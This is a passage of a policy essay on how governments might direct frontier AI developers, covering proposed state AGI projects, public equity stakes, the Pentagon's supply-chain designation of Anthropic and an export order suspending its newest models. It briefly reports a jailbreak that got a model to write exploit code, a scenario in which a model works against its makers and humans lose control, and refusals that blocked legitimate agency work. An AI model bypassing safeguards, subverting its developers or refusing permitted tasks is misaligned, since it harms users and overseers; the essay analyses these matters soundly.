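The most detailed plan for a state-run project is Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make such a project safer if it happens. She warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

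The project's likely purpose, she writes, would be to reach AGI before America's adversaries. A civilian board of technical experts would have binding authority over the work. Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. A supermajority of the board would then have to approve. The stages she suggests are the start of pretraining, the start of post-training, the model's first use inside the project, and any later expansion of its access to data or other systems. Any worried technician could briefly pause a training run, and the president could halt one without anyone else's approval.

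None of these stages includes finding out what the public would pay for. A finished model would first be used internally, for work such as speeding up research, under limits set by the board. Private developers might continue to sell their existing models. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act to monopolize the necessary computing power, which would effectively ban frontier training elsewhere without any change of ownership. Customers would then have to choose among older models.

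Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western technology companies. He models it most closely on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and gain access according to what they contribute. The partners would build a very large computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train a general model on it as a pilot. If the pilot worked, they would build a bigger cluster with each new generation of chips, working towards AGI. The US government would make decisions after consulting the other partners, who could leave if they disagreed.

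The public would still get access. In one version, people in the member countries would use the model through a central service. In another, the project would give the parameters to licensed companies or agencies, which would adapt the model for particular uses and sell access domestically. These licensees would be monitored to stop them from copying the model or training it to have dangerous abilities. Belfield wants companies to profit because he thinks the government needs their willing help.

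His later stages would nevertheless remove much of the competition that Matthew Barnett's forecast relies on. The partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would sell it their best chips first, and might eventually sell them to no one else for a set period. Licensed companies could still compete to adapt the model to what customers want, but they could no longer train a better one from scratch.

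Belfield ranks his proposed partnership above both a private project and a purely national one for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, among other criteria. He ranks a national project as more secure and a private one as more feasible. These rankings are his own judgement, and he doesn't weight the criteria. Part of his case is also dated. He suggested in 2024 that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would likely be beyond the reach of companies and require a state effort. If Day's figure is right, Anthropic alone has promised to spend nearly that much, though not all on one cluster.

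*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines how government involvement might unfold. Early in 2027, officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the field. Industry leaders warn the president that this would destroy what makes the company valuable, and he settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. The new terms come too late to stop China from stealing one of OpenBrain's models. In October, a leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers. The White House responds by setting up an oversight committee of company leaders and officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down when employees protest.

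The story then has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the suspect model, and humans lose control. In the other, it slows down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival companies' AGI projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The government gains a large share of control without buying the company. By then, OpenBrain already gives customers lower priority. To stay ahead, it uses its strongest models to speed up its own research and sells the public a weaker one, before any official tells it to.

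The entries below show who makes each of the four decisions under each design. Some, especially those on instructions, are inferred from the design's structure rather than from an explicit rule.

| Decision | Hastings-Woodhouse's government project | Belfield's allied partnership | *AI 2027* after October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The project aims at AGI ahead of rival states. Its board limits how far AI may automate research. | Washington chooses after consulting allies and companies. The aim is ever larger general models. | Company leaders and officials decide together. Automated AI research comes first. |
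| Trained behaviour | Technical teams train the model and must convince the board that it is safe. | The partnership trains and tests the model. Licensed companies adapt it for customers. | The company trains it under the committee's oversight. |
| Use | The project uses it internally first. Wider access to systems and data needs the board's approval. | Member governments and licensed companies use it, and the public can buy access. | The strongest models stay inside the company. The public gets weaker ones. |
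| Instructions | The project's leaders outrank any user. | Licence terms come first, then the customer's wishes. | The committee's orders win, if the model obeys anyone. |

Hastings-Woodhouse's project would come closest to replacing consumers as the target of the most advanced AI. Belfield's would give governments priority and leave customers with a smaller but real influence. But both would train general models, and a model that can do AI research is also very good at writing software, which businesses already pay for. A state project could therefore produce much of what customers want, even if that wasn't its goal. Customers would lose the most influence over who may use it.

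### Ownership stakes

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed in June 2026 that the public own half of the largest AI companies. His bill would collect the shares through a one-time 50% tax on each company's stock and put them in a national investment fund. He estimates the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. On that estimate, buying the whole industry, including chips and data centres, would cost about $14 trillion, or roughly two years of federal spending.

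Calling the transfer a tax matters because the government owes no compensation for a tax. Companies would almost certainly argue in court that taking half their shares is really a seizure.

According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would control the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that harm Americans and push for policies that help them. Sanders's original plan also gave the government equal representation on company boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, but the summary mentions no reserved seats.

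The fund would hardly need them. It would receive half of the equity, in the same mix of share classes as the shares outstanding, so founders could not keep control by handing over only shares with weak voting rights. Exactly half the votes is enough to block any ordinary resolution, and in practice it is usually enough to elect directors, since some other shareholders never vote.

That would be enough to influence all four decisions, though not necessarily for the sake of state security. The commissioners' mandate covers worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The commission has seats for experts in labour, privacy and AI safety, but none for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. A commission like this might stop a company from selling software that customers want but that replaces workers, and it might also refuse to let the company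 put military work first.

The fund would also have a financial reason to keep customers happy. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion at the start, and nearly all of that would go to the promised payment of more than $1,000 to every American. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares, and selling 5% of its holding every year would cut its stake from 50% to about 30% in ten years. TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing Congress.

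Talks about the government taking smaller stakes in AI companies have gone further. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* relays a report that senior officials held discussions in June with major AI companies, including OpenAI, about voluntarily giving the government shares. In July Altman was proposing that each leading developer contribute 5% of its equity, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The talks were at an early stage and Congress would have to approve the plan, so voting and board rights had not been settled. Anthropic has supported the general idea of public funds that own stakes in AI, but a source told Reuters in July that the company had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape.

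President Trump has liked the idea since June, when he told reporters that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). TAG24 reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use any shares to fund investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national fund. Under either plan, the state would want the shares mainly for the money.

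Trump flatly rejected nationalizing frontier labs in a *TIME* interview published around the start of October, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that he answered "I might" when asked about taking stakes in the two companies. He offered no terms. In late November he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, though Mint reported no talks about one.

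Trump cites Intel as the precedent. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the state no say in any of the four decisions.

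The Intel deal did, however, contain one condition about the business itself. The government received a five-year right to buy more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing arm. Selling that arm would therefore let the government dilute Intel's other shareholders. A similar clause in a deal with OpenAI could penalize it for ending defence work or cutting a research programme that officials valued, without giving the government any voting rights.

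Stakes can also grow. By June 2026 the Intel holding was worth about $50 billion, according to Dolan, who also reports Trump's remark that he "should have asked for more". S. Yash Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization has already begun, and counts equity stakes, subsidies, government purchases, export controls and security vetoes as its early forms. That definition is too broad to be much help here, since an export ban and a board majority affect a company's choice of what to build very differently. Kalash favours small, non-voting stakes, so that the public shares in the profits and governments don't run the companies.

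### Who wants nationalization, and who expects it

Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Altman has said it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he doesn't think this very likely on the current trajectory. His later offer of 5% looks like a much cheaper way to give the government an interest in OpenAI's success. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that they would bring nationalization on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs and refused to work with the military. Karp has an interest in that advice because Palantir sells to the military. But if other executives believe him, they may do more security work voluntarily, and the threat of nationalization would have changed their priorities even if no government carried it out.

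In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs can't be left in charge of it while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. He wants nationalization to protect the public from the companies, but a nationalized lab would answer to whichever officials controlled it, and they might care more about China than about jobs.

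Free-market writers object for roughly that reason. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, has long argued that innovators should not need a government's permission to build, and state ownership is the extreme case of what he opposes. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, another free-market think tank, wrote of the Sanders plan that the senator "wants political control" over AI companies, as Columbia Gorge News reported. His criticism is plainly true of the Sanders plan, but much less true of a government stake on terms like those of the Intel deal.

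Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 remains the best-known dated prediction. He thought the labs might join more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. His forecast could therefore come true with every developer still privately owned, although people often cite it as a prediction of nationalization.

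## Can a government compel a developer to supply AI on the government's terms?

A government can demand a developer's product without taking over the company. Compelled supply means using a legal order or the threat of a penalty to obtain a product or to use it on the government's terms. The US government tried this with Anthropic in 2026. Officials wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The Pentagon threatened to order the company to supply the model anyway, and also threatened to exclude it from military work, but carried out only the second threat.

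### What the Defense Production Act can require

The order would have rested on the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the act might apply to AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

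Agencies mostly use the Act to issue priority orders, which a manufacturer has to fill before its other orders. An AI developer short of computing capacity would have to run the Pentagon's jobs before those of its other customers, but the Pentagon would get the same model as everyone else. This power is well established, and the Pentagon and Anthropic weren't arguing about it.

The president can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can allocate goods, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used these powers in the Korean War to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian production, and in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented how little governments have used the allocation power since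 Korea. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide its limits.

Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order if it doesn't supply what was ordered or if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale. The Commerce Department can override either ground for refusal.

If the Pentagon used the Act to demand the existing Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, government lawyers would argue that this is the same product on different terms, because the model's parameters would not change. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks that either side could win, but that the Act's broad language about conditions favours the government.

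An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them demand products a company doesn't normally make, but Baker replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Anthropic could answer that training a model is a form of expression, so the First Amendment bars the government from dictating it. Courts haven't settled that question. In a related case a decade ago, a New York magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a weaker statute.

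The Act therefore gives the state the clearest authority where using it would change the target of AI least. It clearly allows the state to be served before other customers and may allow it to set the terms of use, but it is doubtful whether the Act allows the state to decide what behaviour a developer trains into its models.

A company might give way before any court ruled on this. Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Politics may restrain the government more than the courts do, because Congress has to keep renewing the Act. The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). As of February, the Act was due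 to expire in September, but President Trump was still using part of it on 22 October to offer finance for oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

### From contract to ultimatum

The best account of the Anthropic dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a separate group of models for national security work, in March 2025, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

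By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to another military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that Congress had written existing surveillance law without AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On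 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he did not, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its contractors or other agencies, or it might instead invoke the Defense Production Act. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and gave this account, which the government did not dispute in court. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the same threat on the day of the meeting, citing unnamed sources. The threat is therefore well established, although no order under the Act followed.

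It is less clear what Hegseth would have ordered. According to Heck, Hegseth spoke of making Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. A source told Salon (2026) that he threatened to make the company produce a model to his wishes, which sounds more like retraining. Heck's account is better evidence because it went unchallenged in court, and it suggests that Hegseth was demanding new terms rather than a retrained model.

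Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal news site, observed that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act in favour of these measures.

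Trump also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out, when the government still demanded the product it had just banned. Amodei had already offered to help with a handover, and nobody tested whether the government could have forced him to.

A supplier can be both essential and a security risk, though Rozenshtein and Lin both thought it inconsistent to call a company a risk while threatening to declare it essential. A factory that makes the only suitable part for a fighter jet is essential, and it is a risk if it might stop deliveries. The government's conduct after the ban is harder to explain. On 4 March, a day after the formal finding against Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

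### Two designations under two laws

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. The government usually applies it to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

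| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
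| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges thought the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during the United States' war with Iran mattered more than a financial loss to one company.

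### The Pentagon's case

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Soldiers would rely on a system they couldn't inspect, made by a company he called hostile. In a later court statement, he added that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions.

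Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Press reports in the court record connect the question to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

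In November Michael argued on CNBC that because the Pentagon's suppliers include companies that build weapons, a product they can't use for weapons is a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description is broader than the two exceptions in Lin's account and would make the dispute look larger than the court record does.

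The fear that a model will fail soldiers is reasonable, but the evidence for it depends on whether the restriction is written into a contract or trained into the model. A contract clause can't stop a model from answering. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military terms, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Only trained refusals could make a model stop in the middle of an operation. Claude had refused some requests at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

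However, the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would have removed two prohibitions from the contract without changing Claude's training. If Amodei was right that Claude made too many mistakes to control weapons, it would have kept making them after he signed.

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin decided that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that it had violated the Fifth Amendment by failing to give the company notice and a hearing beforehand. She found no basis under section 3252 for treating Anthropic as a saboteur. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company had a secret way into installed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of what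 the company had told the press.

She also struck down Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, because the law gave him no power to issue it. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. Anthropic had no right to keep its contract, though the government could not penalize the company further for losing it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the 2018 law, which lets the government act against a risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work as intended. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

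Anthropic might be unable to alter a Claude model once it is installed, but the Pentagon would need newer versions, and Anthropic would train those and decide how each behaved. The majority added that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted to do (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also took seriously Hegseth's "deeply sobering prospect" that models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

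The judges thought Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. They excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and had failed to change his mind. On free speech, they disagreed with Lin about the facts, finding that Hegseth had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term he considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation.

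Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On that reading, the word does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

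The majority's strongest point is that soldiers are in equal danger whether malice or principle causes a model to fail them. A serious problem with its reading is that every AI supplier poses the same kind of risk, since every developer trains its models and decides how the next version will behave. The law then does little to separate a dangerous supplier from an uncooperative one, and leaves that judgement to the defence secretary. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company would count as a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

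The two rulings are legally compatible because section 3252 requires an adversary and the 2018 law does not. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The rulings' accounts of why Hegseth acted are much harder to reconcile.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when he has no evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

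A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They had served under presidents of both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. As MeriTalk reported, they argued that a genuine finding would have started with a specific threat, then weighed the consequences and alternatives before reaching a decision. Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it. The officials called this "conclusion first and justification later", and cited his attacks on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" as signs of the real motive.

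Their other objections concern national security. By excluding Anthropic, the government could lose access to advanced AI while it competes with China. They gave the example of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, which the Pentagon was still interested in. They also feared that developers would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

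The timing objection is persuasive as evidence of motive, but it doesn't prove the risk was imaginary. The warning about safeguards is a prediction, and it applies mainly to companies that want military work, because the label keeps developers out of defence contracts.

The administration asked the full court on 18 November to reject the request, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026)). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

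### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Rozenshtein relayed reports at the time that other leading AI companies had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work and that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed for classified work as well.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The deal allegedly included a "safety layer", which suggests that OpenAI had negotiated some protections too. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, described in Lin's order, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI and was hardly neutral. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

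In one respect this was an ordinary market, in which a large buyer disliked one seller's terms and found others with better ones. But an ordinary buyer can't declare the first seller a national security risk, and the other developers could all see how refusing had hurt Anthropic.

### What the government gained

Of the four decisions, the government made its clearest gain on how AI is used, by removing Anthropic from its supply chain and turning to developers that would allow more uses. It did not obtain Claude for the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. Michael told CNBC in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

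The government also gained some say over whose instructions take priority. Where a developer has accepted "all lawful uses", the military's lawful orders override the developer's own usage policy. This applies only to the military's use of the model, so a bank that uses the same developer's model still works under the commercial terms.

Neither designation required Anthropic to research particular capabilities or train particular behaviour. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still affect training indirectly, since the majority counted trained refusals as part of the risk. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to train a version that refuses less. Claude Gov shows that a developer could do this without changing the product it sells to everyone else.

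The government meanwhile got some of Anthropic's most advanced technology without compelling the company, and this cooperation got officials further than their threats over Claude had. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it, and later gave government partners access. According to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency started using Mythos around mid-April.

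The product seems not to have changed for Anthropic's commercial customers. The dispute was over contract terms for military users, and the commercial model kept its own training, usage policy and real-time safeguards throughout. Even if Amodei had accepted every demand, an insurer using Claude to process claims would have had no reason to notice a difference.

Customers that also sell to the Pentagon were worse off. They may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and end it if told to. The rules are still unclear. In October, the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

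Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed that figure, and investors were not much deterred. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company on the day of Trump's ban, and by June its valuation had more than doubled. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million contract would have come to about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A company can afford to lose a government contract that small, which lends some support to Matthew Barnett's view that customers have more influence over developers than governments do.

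Hegseth's wider order could have given the government much more leverage over Anthropic. The cloud companies that Anthropic depends on also sell to the military. If the order had forced them to choose between the two, and they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic could have struggled to serve any customers and would have had a strong reason to accept whatever terms the government set. Lin's ruling blocked that order, and the D.C. Circuit's decision did not revive it.

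## Can a government decide which AI models customers may use?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the military's own use of Claude. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order went further and cut off all customers worldwide from Anthropic's two newest models for more than two weeks. The order relied on export control law, which restricts giving listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign persons, including those inside the United States.

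### How using a model can count as an export

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Under these rules, an engineer in California who gives a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported it to China, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

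The US Commerce Department usually imposes controls by publishing rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that officials had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

This law is hard to apply to a hosted model, because customers only send prompts and receive replies, while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might claim to control. The parameters are the clearest case, since anyone who has them has the technology, but controlling them would affect a developer's foreign employees and no ordinary users. Dangerous outputs, such as attack code, might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or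 use controlled items. The broadest claim is that any access to the running model is an export.

That last claim is the weakest. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests its members thought the law didn't already cover it.

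The government's best reply may be that access could give away the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

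### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. American and British government testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

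At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer (2026) puts the time the company had at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced. Its older models stayed available. Businesses that had built the new ones into their daily work stopped mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

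The letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the concern about those services had a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, which makes a ruling on the broader question less likely.

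### Why the government acted

The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Rozenshtein quotes the fullest account of the government's side, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused.

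The trusted company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic added that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

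Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it named the models, so the results would be easy to contradict if they were wrong. They are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials could still have worried that one jailbreak meant there were others, since Fable without its safeguards is Mythos. But that worry applies to any powerful model with imperfect safeguards, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities.

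There are other explanations for the order. Tech Policy Press relayed a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it through distillation. This would explain why the letter cited military intelligence. The digital rights group EFF thinks the order was political and followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. Defense Secretary Hegseth openly celebrated the order, which lends that reading some support, although the government lifted the order in less than three weeks. The government may well have had more than one motive.

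### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts 18 days of shutdown and complains that the government has no standard process for judging a model's risks and no remedy proportionate to them.

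Lutnick acted after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The main addition was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's output and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier, trained in close cooperation with the government, stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

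Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so a customer fixing an ordinary bug may get the older model's answer. Government pressure therefore changed how the product behaves, although the change Anthropic describes was to the filter around Fable, not to Fable itself. This limit on behaviour differs from the earlier example of an assistant that hides a flaw in a router, because Anthropic tells users when it has blocked a request and they can take their work elsewhere.

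Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It would also set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a "significant" amount of compute for government testing and research. Anthropic didn't call these commitments conditions of the restoration, and some of them continued earlier work. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

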